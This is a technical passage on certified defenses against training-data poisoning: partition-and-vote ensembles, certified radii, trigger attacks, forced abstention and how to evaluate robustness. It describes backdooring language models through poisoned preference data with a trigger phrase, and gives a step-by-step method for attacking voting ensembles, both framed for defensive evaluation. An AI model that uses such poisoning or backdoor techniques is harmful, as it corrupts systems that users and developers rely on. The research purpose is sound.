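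If the attacker wants to change one particular decision, such as the result of a certain loan application, the curve says little about their chances. That input has its own radius, and the developer should look it up. An attacker who would settle for any of several targets has much better odds than the curve suggests. With ten images picked at random and a budget of 10, the chance that at least one is correct but uncertified is

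1 − (1 − 0.2371)^10 ≈ 93%

Spammers and malware authors write their own inputs, so they can also keep editing a file until the vote on it is close.

An attacker can find the close votes by training a copy of the ensemble if the data and code are public, or a rough imitation on similar data if they aren't. If the service shows users the radius of each answer, the attacker doesn't need to train either one.

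### Whether low radii cluster

A single curve for a whole test set can hide a class or group with much smaller radii than the rest. Few papers break the figures down, but Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, report them by class for malware detection. They used EMBER, a dataset with 600,000 training files, and poisoned 0.1% of it with an attack meant to pass malware off as harmless software. The defenses they tested included DPA with 3,000 parts.

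They counted a prediction as certified if it could withstand 600 modified files. That is a symmetric difference of 1,200, so the winning class needed a lead of at least 2,400 votes. The results for ordinary files, with no trigger, were:

| Type of file | Correct and certified | Wrong but certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 64.58% | 1.97% | 33.45% |
| Harmless | 78.96% | 7.91% | 13.14% |

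Malware was uncertified about two and a half times as often as harmless software, and malware is the class an attacker wants misclassified. The poison may have lowered some of the certified radii, but the gap was almost the same on two other poisoned versions of the dataset, which suggests another cause. Only a run on clean data could confirm that.

There is less evidence on rare groups. *Abstract Gradient Training* describes a retinal-scan classifier that was first trained without the rarest class, Drusen, and then fine-tuned on it. About 600 mislabelled samples in a batch of 6,000 were enough to reduce the certified accuracy to that of the original model, so fine-tuning no longer had a guaranteed benefit. Those samples were 10% of the batch but 20% of its Drusen samples. A budget stated as a share of the whole dataset can therefore understate how much of a rare class the attacker could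 corrupt. The experiment doesn't compare Drusen with the common classes, so it is not evidence that rare classes have smaller radii. They plausibly do in DPA, because each base model is trained on very few examples of them.

### Pointwise and collective certificates

Levine and Feizi note that the curve above allows the attacker a separate budget for each test image. A real attacker produces one poisoned training set, and all the predictions come from it.

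Suppose three base models classify three malicious files, and each file gets two correct votes:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| File 1 | Malware | Malware | Harmless |
| File 2 | Harmless | Malware | Malware |
| File 3 | Malware | Harmless | Malware |

One poison can overturn any of the three results, so the pointwise certified accuracy at a budget of 1 is zero. But an attacker who takes over model A changes only the results for files 1 and 3, and models B and C also affect only two files each. At least one file therefore stays correct whichever model the attacker takes over. A collective certificate proves this kind of bound on how many predictions one poisoned training set can change.

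Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, turn this into an optimization problem. For an ensemble like DPA, let a_g be 1 if the attacker controls base model g and 0 if not. If the original winner on input x is class A, with V(A) votes, then after the attack it keeps

V(A) − (number of controlled models that voted for A)

and a rival B can have as many as

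V(B) + (number of controlled models that did not vote for B)

The prediction counts as changed if some rival now beats A. The solver chooses a_g to change as many test predictions as possible, subject to Σ a_g ≤ r, where r is the budget. Subtracting that maximum from the size of the test set gives the number of predictions guaranteed to stay the same. For certified accuracy, the solver counts changes only among correct predictions.

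The problem is NP-hard, so exact solutions quickly become impractical as it grows. Chen and colleagues therefore also split the test set into small groups, solve each group separately and add up the results. This gives the attacker the full budget for each group, so the total can overstate the damage but never understate it. With one input per group, the method reduces to the pointwise certificate.

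The table below gives results for test sets of 10,000 inputs, including those the ensemble gets wrong. The Bank dataset is about the success of telephone marketing, and the Electricity dataset is about power prices. I calculated the counts from the published numbers of unchanged predictions.

| Dataset | Base models | Budget | Predictions exposed one at a time | Most that one poisoned set can change |
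|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 20 | 1 | 142 | 85 |
| Bank | 20 | 1 | 401 | 282 |
| Bank | 20 | 5 | 5,314 | 5,070 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 2,732 | 2,146 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 4,680 | 4,088 |

On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10, certified accuracy rises from 47.05% to 51.13%. These figures come from the grouped method, so the true joint damage may be smaller. The collective view helps most when the budget is small, because a large budget gives the attacker many more combinations of base models to choose from, and one of them will usually overturn most of the exposed predictions together.

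Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for a single poison. One poison might change the prediction for any of 230 CIFAR-10 images, but no single poison can change more than 136 of those predictions at once.

The same method exposed a weakness in ordinary bagging. With 50 random subsamples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the guarantee fell to zero at a budget of 5. Each image appears in one subsample on average, but by chance about two dozen of the 50,000 appear in six or more, so five well-chosen images can affect more than half the base models. The probabilistic certificate for bagging covers a vote over all possible subsamples, where every image appears equally often. Chen and colleagues propose assigning images by hashing, as DPA does.

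They argue that the collective view is more practical because poisoning affects all predictions at once. That is true of an attacker who wants to make a spam filter generally unreliable. But a collective certificate is the wrong guarantee against the loan applicant, who needs to change only one decision, because it doesn't identify which predictions are safe. It also covers only the inputs included in the calculation. If some errors are more harmful than others, the developer could have the solver maximize total harm instead of the number of changed predictions.

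The names of these measures are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues use "certified fraction" for what Levine and Feizi call "certified accuracy", and use "certified accuracy" for the collective figure. *Run-Off Election* (2023), which improves DPA's voting rule, also reports certified fraction. An evaluator comparing two papers should check whether the attacker gets a fresh budget for each input.

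### Inputs with triggers

A photograph with a sticker added is a different input from the original, and the base models vote on it separately. If the original has a radius of 20, the version with the sticker could have any radius, or a different label.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on EMBER. Their attack changes up to three features of some harmless training files, then makes the same changes to malware at test time. Adding this trigger to the malware reduced the share that DPA classified correctly with a certificate from 64.58% to 19.59%, and raised the share that it certified as harmless from 1.97% to 24.87%.

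These certificates can all be valid. The attacker modified 600 training files, which is within the certified budget, so a DPA ensemble trained on the clean data would also have classified the certified test files as harmless. The trigger alone was enough to produce that label.

PECAN, the defense that Zhang and colleagues propose, covers both the poison and the trigger. It splits the data as DPA does, then runs a test-time certifier on each base model. The certifier tries to prove that no trigger up to a given size would change that model's vote, and any vote without such a proof goes to the attacker. If N₁ is the number of proven votes for the winner, N₂ the number for the runner-up and N₃ the number of unproven votes, the radius is

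⌊ (N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2 ⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. A radius of zero still protects against the trigger alone, and a negative result means no guarantee.

With more than two classes, this formula can overstate the radius. Suppose 50 models cast 30 votes for "cat", 11 for "dog" and nine for "horse", and the certifier fails on two of the cat votes and six of the dog votes. The runner-up, "dog", has five proven votes, so the formula gives (28 − 5 − 8) / 2, which rounds down to 7. But "horse" has nine proven votes. If it also gets the eight unproven votes, and six poisons each move one vote from "cat" to "horse", then "horse" wins 23 to 22. Using the largest number of proven votes for any rival gives the correct radius of 5. Malware detection has only two classes, so the results below are unaffected.

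The undefended network labelled 66.37% of the triggered malware as harmless. PECAN certified a wrong label for 1.18%, but it certified the correct label for only 21.39% and left 77.43% uncertified. Even without triggers, it left 64.91% of malware and 40.96% of harmless files uncertified. The certificate still holds when the developer has only the poisoned data and the triggered file, as long as the changes to each are within the stated limits. Computing time is also an obstacle, since a more precise certifier took 42 minutes to check one small image on 100 larger networks.

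*Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024) divides the features, rather than the training examples, among the base models. Each model might see every training image but only one pixel in every hundred. An attacker who controls a pixel can change it in all the training images and in the test image, and still affect only one vote. The radius is therefore half the vote gap, measured in features, and a feature that the attacker changes in both training and testing counts once.

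On CIFAR-10, this method had a median radius of 13 pixels out of 1,024, with a clean accuracy of 62.4%. On MNIST, the median was 12 pixels out of 784. The method suits a network of sensors in which each supplies one column, because one compromised sensor can corrupt every row, which DPA would treat as changing the whole dataset. The main guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't change the labels, and the defense doesn't cover inserted or deleted examples.

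Feature partitioning also does better when the trigger always uses the same features. Zhang and colleagues compared the two defenses on EMBER, first with one three-feature trigger and then with three, which together could change nine features. The share of triggered malware that feature partitioning certified correctly fell from 34.26% to 13.10%, while PECAN's share rose from 21.39% to 26.99%.

### A certificate protects the label, not its own radius

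Many systems would abstain when the certified radius is too small and pass the input to a person or a simpler program. This prevents some wrong answers, but an attacker can then aim to force abstention, which usually takes fewer poisoned examples than causing a wrong answer.

Each well-placed poison narrows the vote gap by two, so it lowers the radius by one. If a system answers only when the radius is at least T, an input with a clean radius of R can therefore be pushed into refusal with

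R − T + 1

poisons. Take the 30-to-11 vote, which has a radius of 9, and suppose deployment requires a radius of 5. Five poisons can change the vote to 25 to 16, which has a radius of 4, and the system refuses to answer. Changing the label takes ten poisons. Getting the system to accept the wrong label takes 15, which make the vote 15 to 26. The threshold makes a wrong answer harder to produce and a refusal easier.

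To guarantee an answer after q poisons, an input needs a clean radius of at least T + q. The certified-accuracy curve therefore also gives the share of correct answers that an attacker might turn into refusals:

forced-abstention rate = (certified accuracy at T) − (certified accuracy at T + q)

With a threshold of 5, the CIFAR-10 ensemble correctly answers 58.07% of test images before an attack. Five poisons could force refusal on up to 11.63% of all images, ten on up to 24.61% and 15 on up to 38.71%. These figures are pointwise, so one poisoned training set may not force all the refusals at once. A developer could bound the joint effect by changing Chen and colleagues' problem to count inputs whose radius falls below T.

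### Triggers that cause refusal

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) attacks systems that refuse to answer when a certifier can't prove a prediction stable. The certifiers protect against small changes to the test input (evasion), but not against poisoning. The attack adds a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to some images, gives those images random labels and puts them in the training set. The network can't learn a stable answer for images with the patch, so its predictions on them are too close between classes for the certifier to prove them stable.

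On MNIST, the certifier normally approved 88.3% of predictions on images with the patch. This fell to 8.9% when poison made up 0.5% of the training data and to 3.5% at 1%, although the main results give 15.6% at 1% for what appear to be the same settings. The approval rate on ordinary images barely changed, so routine testing would not reveal the attack. On traffic signs, with networks trained to be provably stable, 1% poison reduced approval from 83.0% to 40.8%.

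The attack did not always cause refusals. With provable training against the largest changes tested on MNIST, the certifier approved 93.6% of predictions on patched images. But those networks misclassified most patched images, so many of the approved predictions were stable but wrong. The drop of up to 95 percentage points reported in the paper's abstract for 1% poison comes from a different attack, in which the attacker controls the training.

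The harm depends on what happens after a refusal. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that sends uncertified files to human reviewers. Suppose it receives 100,000 files a day and normally refuses 2% of them, so reviewers check 2,000. If an attacker gets a trigger into a code library that 10% of the files use, and the system refuses 96.5% of those files, the reviewers would have to check about 11,450 files a day. Honest developers who use the library would also have to wait.

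Existing backdoor defenses did little to stop the attack. Two detectors missed it, and pruning inactive neurons raised the approval rate on patched images to only 38.0%, compared with 90.8% on ordinary ones. Lorenz and colleagues call for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. The falling-radius calculation gives DPA such a guarantee against poisoning, but not against triggers. In the EMBER experiment, adding the trigger raised DPA's uncertified share of malware from 33.45% to 55.54%, although the attack was designed to cause wrong answers. PECAN has the same problem, because a trigger can make its test-time certifiers fail on more of the base models. Its uncertified share rose from 64.91% to 77.43%.

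An attacker can also reduce the certified radii of a whole class. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) made imperceptible changes to training images of one class and kept their labels. This cut the class's average certified radius by more than 30%, again for certificates against changes to the test input. Evaluators need attacks that target the radius directly, because an attack designed for ordinary training would not have revealed this weakness. On CIFAR-10, such an attack reduced accuracy on the target class from 92.71% to 0.36% for an ordinary network, but only from 88.84% to 88.38% for one trained with random noise.

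An attacker who can only submit inputs can force refusals by sending ones with close votes, which fills the review queue but doesn't directly affect anyone else's answers. An attacker who can poison the training data can cause refusals on other people's inputs and use a trigger to choose when they happen.

### What to measure

An evaluator can get most of the necessary figures from the saved votes, without training anything new:

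1. **Worst-group certified accuracy.** Calculate certified accuracy separately for each class, data source and important user group, and report the lowest. For DPA on EMBER without triggers, this is 64.58% for malware, while an equal mix of malware and harmless files would give 71.77%. In a group of only 50 test inputs, each input changes the result by two percentage points, so small groups need more test data.
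2. **Radius at chosen targets.** Before looking at any radii, list the inputs that an attacker would most want to change. Then report the smallest radius among them and how many fall below the expected budget. If triggers are part of the threat, use a joint certificate. Details of individual targets should stay confidential, because they would help an attacker choose.
3. **Forced-abstention rate for each budget.** State the threshold T and calculate the rate for several values of q. If the system handles 100,000 inputs a day and the rate is 11.63%, the fallback may need to take 11,630 more than usual. Triggers need a separate test, with poison designed to cause refusals.

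## Measuring the gap between certified and achieved robustness

An input with a small certified radius may withstand far more poisons than the proof covers. To find out how cautious a certificate is, the evaluator has to compare it with attacks. Let m be the fewest changes to the training set that would change the prediction on a given input. A certified radius of r proves that m is at least r + 1, and an attack that succeeds with a changes proves that m is at most a. If the 30-to-11 vote has a radius of 9 and the best known attack needs 40 insertions, then

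10 ≤ m ≤ 40

The gap narrows when a better proof raises the lower bound on robustness or a better attack reduces the upper bound. A failed attack changes neither bound, because a different set of poisons of the same size might have worked. Both bounds must use the same distance. DPA counts an altered image as one deletion and one insertion, so an attack that alters 40 images counts as 80.

### Where the slack comes from

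The slack in DPA's certificate comes mainly from assuming that one poisoned example controls a whole vote. How accurate this assumption is depends largely on how much data each base model has. In Levine and Feizi's two-digit MNIST ensemble, each base model has a single label, and flipping it reverses the vote, so the assumption holds exactly and the certificate has no slack against label flips. When CIFAR-10 is split into 50 parts, each base model trains on about 1,000 images, and one bad image is much less likely to control its vote.

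The proof also makes two smaller assumptions that favor the attacker. It assumes that the attacker can choose which parts to poison, and that every model trained on a poisoned part votes for the runner-up.

Jia and colleagues proved that nobody can improve bagging's radius without further assumptions. Their theorem shows that for any larger poisoning budget, some learning algorithm produces the same votes on the clean data and fails under poisoning. One such algorithm might behave normally until its subsample contains a poisoned image, then always answer "dog". The developer's network produced the same votes but probably doesn't behave like that, although a proof that uses only the votes can't rule it out. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an attacker can defeat this network with one more poison than the radius.

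### Changing how the ensemble trains and votes

Finite aggregation restricts the attacker's choice of models. As *Run-Off Election* describes it, one hash function puts each training sample into one of kd buckets, and a second sends each bucket to d of the kd base models. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, as in DPA with k parts. A poisoned sample reaches d models instead of one, but there are d times as many votes.

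Finite aggregation's gain over DPA comes from the fixed groups. Against DPA, an attacker can pick ten models that all vote "cat". Under finite aggregation, each poison reaches a fixed group of d models, and reaching those that already vote "dog" doesn't help the attacker. The developer can therefore calculate how much each bucket could narrow the vote gap and add up the largest reductions until the gap closes. However, the developer has to train d times as many models.

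Run-off election adds a second round to the DPA vote, in which every model votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. If a DPA vote is 30 for "cat", 11 for "dog" and nine for other classes, those last nine votes don't affect which of the two leaders wins. If seven of those nine models score "cat" above "dog", the run-off is 37 to 13, and that lead withstands 12 poisons instead of 9 (if "cat" wins ties). The certificate also has to cover attacks that push "cat" out of the top two in the first round, or that get a different rival into the run-off that does better against it. The certified radius is the smallest number of poisons that the prediction is guaranteed to withstand across all these attacks.

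Adding a run-off to finite aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on traffic signs. In some settings, DPA with a run-off beat finite aggregation with about 1/32 of the training computation. Clean accuracy may fall slightly, because the second round relies on how models rank classes other than their top prediction.

Ghitu and Wicker tried the same rule on ensembles of 20 language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Against nine poisons, ordinary voting certified the first token of the response on 45.5% of prompts for OLMo-1B and 9.6% for Gemma2-2B. A run-off raised these figures to 62.0% and 42.4%.

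Both methods produce a new system with its own strengths and weaknesses, so an evaluator can't combine a certificate for the run-off version with an attack result for plain DPA.

### Certificates that look inside the base models

A developer can also prove a larger certified radius for the same ensemble. Suppose changing any base model's vote takes five label flips. Overturning the 30-to-11 vote requires ten models to switch from "cat" to "dog", or 50 flips, so the certified radius is 49 instead of 9.

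In practice, some models are easier to change than others. EnsembleCert, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' method, finds the fewest flips that would move each model to each class, then computes the combination of moves that takes the attacker the fewest flips in total. Switching a model from "cat" to "dog" narrows the gap between those classes by two votes. Switching it to a third class narrows the gap by one, but may take far fewer flips. Switching a model from "horse" to "dog" also narrows it by one. The calculation is a form of the knapsack problem, and its running time grows with the square of the number of parts.

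The first step requires base models simple enough to analyse exactly. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use infinitely wide neural networks, which are equivalent to simpler methods that compare the test input with each training example. With suitable settings, such a network predicts by a weighted vote of its training labels. Suppose five labels in a two-class problem contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and −2 towards the current answer, a total of 12. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so to change the answer the attacker must flip labels whose contributions add up to more than 6, half the total. This takes at least two flips, such as the labels contributing 5 and 4, so the prediction withstands exactly one flip.

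On CIFAR-10, with networks strongly regularized to avoid fitting individual examples too closely, this certified a median of 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000, which is the 26.5% improvement mentioned earlier. That improvement is between ensembles of the same type of base model. It is not a record for the dataset, because Levine and Feizi's SS-DPA had already reached a median of 392 flips with 1,000 parts and different classifiers. Their median is also stricter, because it counts every test input, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only those the ensemble classifies correctly.

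The slack also depended on the learner. With weak regularization, a few flips could control a base model even when it had plenty of data, so the one-flip assumption was nearly right and the certified median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. With strong regularization, more parts made the ensemble weaker. On the two-digit version of MNIST, a single strongly regularized model still had nearly 80% certified accuracy at the budget where the best ensemble of such models had fallen to zero. Both certificates are exact in this two-class case, so splitting the data actually made the classifier easier to attack.

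EnsembleCert's published results cover only label flips. For a network of ordinary width, its certificate is approximate, and the approximation improves as the network gets wider. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 5 seconds with 50 parts and just under two minutes with 500. At 5 seconds per image, certifying 10,000 test images would take about 14 hours.

*Abstract Gradient Training* works on networks of ordinary width and needs no ensemble. After each training update, it computes a range for each weight, wide enough to include every value the allowed poisoning could have produced. After training, it certifies a prediction if the winning class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score. The method can handle altered, added and removed points. However, each range is an overestimate and feeds into the next update, so the ranges tend to widen as training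 continues.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier version of this method gives useless bounds after a few updates, especially with many classes, and had been tested only on small networks. Its bounds can still help inside an ensemble. When they used the bounds to certify base models with a single linear layer, with CIFAR-10 split into a small number of parts, certified accuracy was substantially higher than SS-DPA's.

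### Exact answers on very small problems

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) computes both bounds together, for the damage an attacker could do with a fixed poisoning budget. It encodes the choice of poison, every training update and the final test predictions as one optimization problem. Any poisoned dataset the solver finds is a working attack, so the damage it does is a lower bound on the worst case. The solver also keeps a proven upper bound on the damage from all possible attacks within the budget. When the two bounds are equal, they give the exact worst-case damage.

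The models have a single linear layer, and the training sets have between 80 and 320 points. On a synthetic dataset with 100 training points, the solver found the exact worst case within an hour only for five label flips or fewer. With six or more, it ran out of time, but the upper bound it had reached on the worst case was still a valid certificate. The number of possible attacks grows quickly with the number of flips, from about 3.9 million ways to choose four labels out of 100 to 17 trillion ways to choose ten. Sosnin and colleagues found that existing methods based on weight ranges certified an accuracy of 0% in every setting they tested, which they attribute to the small datasets.

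The exact results hold for one random seed and one data order. They assume each poisoned point replaces a clean one, so they don't cover an attacker who adds points to the dataset. The results are mainly useful for research, because they show what the worst attack looks like. In a regression task with 320 patients, the most disruptive attack changed 50 target values so that the training loss swung up and down instead of settling.

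### Attacks on voting ensembles

For larger models, the upper bound has to come from attacks that researchers design. Wang and Feizi cite earlier tests in which DPA and finite aggregation resisted several published attacks fairly well compared with other defenses. They attribute this to what they call poisoning overfitting, which is different from the vote-counting argument behind the certificate. An ensemble may therefore survive an attack for reasons that its certificate doesn't cover, and those reasons may not hold against a different attack.

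In a recent example with language models, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a set of human preferences between responses by rewriting the preferred responses to mention a target such as Tesla. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. They compared a single model trained on all the data with a vote among 20 models, each trained on one part of it. The table shows how many percentage points more often responses to triggered prompts mentioned the target than a clean model's responses did.

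| Model | Target | Single model | Ensemble of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 48.9 | 5.7 |
| OLMo-1B | Trump | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 40.5 | 2.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 13.3 | 1.1 |

The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons, which covered three models, four targets and two levels of randomness in the output. The certificate can't explain this, because with 20 parts the radius can't exceed 10 examples, far fewer than the attack poisoned. Poison at this rate almost certainly reached all 20 parts, leaving no clean models to outvote the poisoned ones.

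One possible explanation is the amount of training. To keep the total the same, Ghitu and Wicker trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each ensemble member for 250. In both cases the learning rate rose gradually over the first 100 steps, which is 2% of the single model's training but 40% of each member's. The members may have learned less from the data, including the backdoor. Testing one member on its own would help settle this. If it also rarely mentions the target, something other than the vote stopped the attack.

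Voting on one word fragment at a time may also have helped, because poisoned models that would mention Tesla at different points in the response can each be outvoted. An attacker could get around this by using the same sentence in every poisoned response, so that the poisoned models vote for the same words in the same order.

Ghitu and Wicker used a published attack and don't describe adapting it to the ensemble. Their result is good evidence about an attacker who doesn't know that the developer uses a vote, but weak evidence about one who does.

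### Designing an attack for the ensemble

A fair test should use an attacker who knows how the ensemble works. For DPA, the evaluator can build the attack one part at a time:

1. Pick the target inputs. If the attacker would accept any of several targets, start with those that have the narrowest vote gaps.
2. For each target, list the base models that vote for the current winner. Poisoning a model that already votes for the runner-up is a waste.
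3. For each model on the list, search for the fewest poisons in its part that make it vote for the runner-up. All the poisons should favour the same rival.
4. Add up the cheapest parts until there are enough to overturn the vote.
5. Put all the poisons into the dataset, retrain the affected parts and count the votes again.

The insertions needed to change each model add up because the parts are independent, so poisoning one doesn't make another easier or harder to change. If the ten "cat" models that are easiest to change in the 30-to-11 vote need 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 insertions, then 47 insertions overturn the result, and the number needed is between 10 and 47. Each search involves only a small model trained on a fraction of the data, so it should take much less compute than attacking a model trained on everything.

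For this attack to work, the attacker must control which part each poison lands in. Wang and Feizi argue that researchers have overestimated how easy this is, because DPA's original pixel-sum hash was only a convenience for experiments. They multiply each input value by a random number before adding, then reduce the sum modulo a large prime. An attacker who doesn't know the random numbers can't choose where a poison lands.

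In that case, poisons land in parts at random, so some land in parts that already vote "dog" or already contain a poison. Even if one poison were enough to control a model, overturning the 30-to-11 vote would take about 17 poisons on average instead of ten. The certified radius remains 9 because the proof has to allow for a lucky attacker. The evaluator should run the attack both with and without knowledge of the hash, since the hash could leak.

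An attacker who can choose which parts to poison could also have used the poison more effectively in the language-model experiment. Poisoning 10% of the whole dataset poisons about 10% of each of the 20 parts. Concentrating the same number of altered examples in 11 parts would poison about 18% of each, and the 11 models trained on them would form a majority.

### The lethal dose conjecture

If the true number is between 10 and 47, the evaluator may wonder whether another defense could withstand hundreds of poisons on the same data. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to classify a particular input correctly, no defense trained on N samples can tolerate more than N/n poisons for that input, up to a constant factor. They assume the attacker knows the distribution of the clean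 data and can insert and remove samples.

Intuitively, if N/n of the N samples are poisoned, a random draw of n samples will contain one poisoned sample on average, so a learner that needs n samples to learn the task will have trouble getting n clean ones.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for some simplified problems. In one, the images form k perfectly separated clusters, one per class, and the learner only has to match labels to clusters. It needs on the order of k samples, because it has to see some from the right cluster. With N = 50,000 images and k = 10 classes, each cluster has 5,000 images. An attacker who relabels half the cats as dogs and half the dogs as cats changes 5,000 labels, which is N/k. The two clusters then have the same mixture of labels, so no learner can tell which one is cats and which is dogs. The other proofs cover unrelated inputs that a learner can only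 memorize, and classes whose points follow bell-shaped distributions of equal width.

If the conjecture is true in general, no defense can beat DPA by more than a constant factor, as long as DPA's base models favour the right answer by a clear margin and use the most data-efficient learner available. The developer can split N samples into N/n parts of n samples each, and DPA's radius is then a fixed fraction of N/n. The size of the constant factor still matters to an evaluator. For 50,000 images in parts of 1,000, N/n is 50 and the 30-to-11 vote has a radius of 9, but the conjecture does not determine whether the real limit is 20 or 200.

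Certificates improve when the base models learn better from small datasets. Wang and colleagues tested this with stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image). On CIFAR-10, the base models reached their previous accuracy with half the data, so the developer could double the number of parts. The number of poisons DPA could withstand roughly doubled at a similar certified accuracy, and on traffic signs it more than tripled.

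Augmentation may not account for the whole gain, because the new models also trained for at least three times as many passes through the data, with a smaller batch size and learning rate. One set of augmentation rules for the CIFAR-10 test was also learned from CIFAR-10 itself, which in a real system would be another shared step that voids the certificate. Rules learned from ImageNet gave a similar improvement without this problem.

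### The price in accuracy and computing time

Wang and Feizi measured the loss of accuracy on their reduced-resolution version of ImageNet. They made the base models narrower as the number of parts grew, to save computation. In the table, "right in 100 guesses" means the true class was among the system's top 100 of 1,000 classes.

| Parts | Largest possible radius | Right on first guess | Right in 100 guesses | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
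|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defense) | none | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 1 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 2 | 32.1% | 92.0% | 3.3 hours | 30 seconds |
| 7 | 3 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds |
| 9 | 4 | 23.6% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours | 56 seconds |
| 16 | 8 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds |

Certifying against a single change lowers accuracy by almost 17 percentage points. Most of the loss comes from giving each model less data. When Wang and Feizi halved the width of the single model, as they did for the four-part ensemble, its accuracy fell by less than two points. The loss is much smaller on the easier task, so aggregation suits problems that a model can learn from a small fraction of the data.

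Training the ensembles was faster than training the single model because the narrower base models need less computation. Prediction was slower, but the 16-part ensemble took only about six times as long as the single model. Slow prediction was a much bigger problem for Ghitu and Wicker's 500 adapters.

A developer can estimate the loss of accuracy before training a whole ensemble, because voting improved on the average base model by only 3 to 8 points on this dataset. The developer can train one model on a third of the data, another on a tenth and so on, and stop when the accuracy becomes unacceptable. If the smallest acceptable training set has 5,000 of the 50,000 samples, the ensemble can have about ten parts, and no prediction can have a radius above 5.

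### Reporting all the results at the same budget

Published certificates and attacks often use different budgets, which makes them hard to compare. Ghitu and Wicker's results for 20 OLMo-1B models, with ordinary voting and the same randomness setting throughout, are an example:

| Budget | Certified | Attack on the ensemble | Attack on a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 examples | First word fragment can't change on 45.5% of prompts | Not reported | Not reported |
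| 10% of the dataset | Nothing | Tesla mentions rise by 2.8 points | Tesla mentions rise by 34.2 points |

No row has all three results, and the certificate and the attacks also measure different outcomes. We can't tell from these figures how many poisons the ensemble could withstand beyond its certified radius, or whether nine examples would have harmed the single model.

For a classifier, the evaluator should choose a few poisoning budgets and report three figures at each: the ensemble's certified accuracy, its accuracy after the best attack designed for it, and an undefended model's accuracy after the best attack designed for that model. All three should use the same test inputs, counting unit and permitted changes. The budgets should include zero, the evaluator's estimate of the real attacker's budget, and at least one large enough for the attack on the ensemble to succeed. The report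 should also state how much computation each attack used, because a quick search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety.

At a budget of zero, the difference between the undefended model's accuracy and the ensemble's is the accuracy lost by using the defense. At higher budgets, the ensemble's worst-case accuracy lies somewhere between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the attacks tested. The undefended model may still have the highest average accuracy. If nine poisons lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 85%, the network would still make about half as many mistakes as an unattacked 50-part DPA ensemble, which is about 70% accurate.

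Those nine poisons might still be enough to change the one decision the attacker cares about. The evaluator should therefore also report separately, for chosen targets, the share certified at each budget and the share whose decisions the attacker changed in the ensemble and in the undefended model.

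## Deciding what assurance to claim from a narrow certificate

An evaluator who has measured certified accuracy and run the best available attacks still has to decide what the developer may tell customers and auditors. Researchers disagree about how much a certificate should reassure anyone. They mainly debate evasion, where the attacker changes a test input, and only some of their arguments apply to poisoning.

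### The dispute over certificates

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may be security theatre, making people feel safer without making them much safer. A certified prediction can be wrong or already under attack. People may also take "guarantee" to mean blanket protection and neglect other security measures. An attacker who can see certified radii learns where to look for successful attacks and where not to, so Cullen and colleagues would show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

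One of their examples is a classifier that gives every input the same answer with the same 75% confidence. Every prediction gets a certificate, but the certificates give the user no information.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) take the opposing view in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, where ℓp refers to a family of measures of how large a change is. They argue that a certificate, unlike a test against known attacks, ends the cycle of attack and repair for the changes it covers. They regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical systems, but accept that real attackers may make larger ones.

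Theorems in the two papers seem to contradict each other. Cullen and colleagues state that a certificate's existence gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. Mangal and colleagues prove that if a system answers only when it can certify its prediction up to a distance ε, no input it answers is an adversarial example.

Both theorems are correct, because the second assumes that the attacker moved the input by at most ε. The original input then lies within ε of the one the system received, so the certificate ensures that both get the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker known to stay within ε. The disagreement is about whether a developer can ever know that an attacker will do so.

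### Which arguments apply to poisoning

A developer can sometimes know how many training examples an attacker could poison, because that number depends on who can write to the dataset, which the developer can restrict and record. A bound of nine changes is therefore easier to justify for a dataset that a few identified employees maintain than for a crawl of the open web. Bounds on changes to test inputs are harder to justify, because anyone who submits an input can change it as much as they like.

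An ensemble of fifty base models that always answer "cat" is useless, yet it has a certified radius of at least 24 on every image. Its certified accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%, so the problem is obvious if the developer reports certified accuracy alongside the radii. This check needs correct labels, which a developer doesn't have for live inputs.

Overconfident readers are a greater worry with poisoning certificates than with test-time ones, because users can look at a test input but never see the training set. Ghitu and Wicker, for example, end their abstract by saying that their contributions "enable certified deployment of language models in security-critical applications". In their impact statement, after the conclusion, they list test-time evasion, prompt-based attacks and triggered backdoors as open problems, and call the work a step towards security and not a complete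 solution. The impact statement is more accurate, but many people will read only the abstract.

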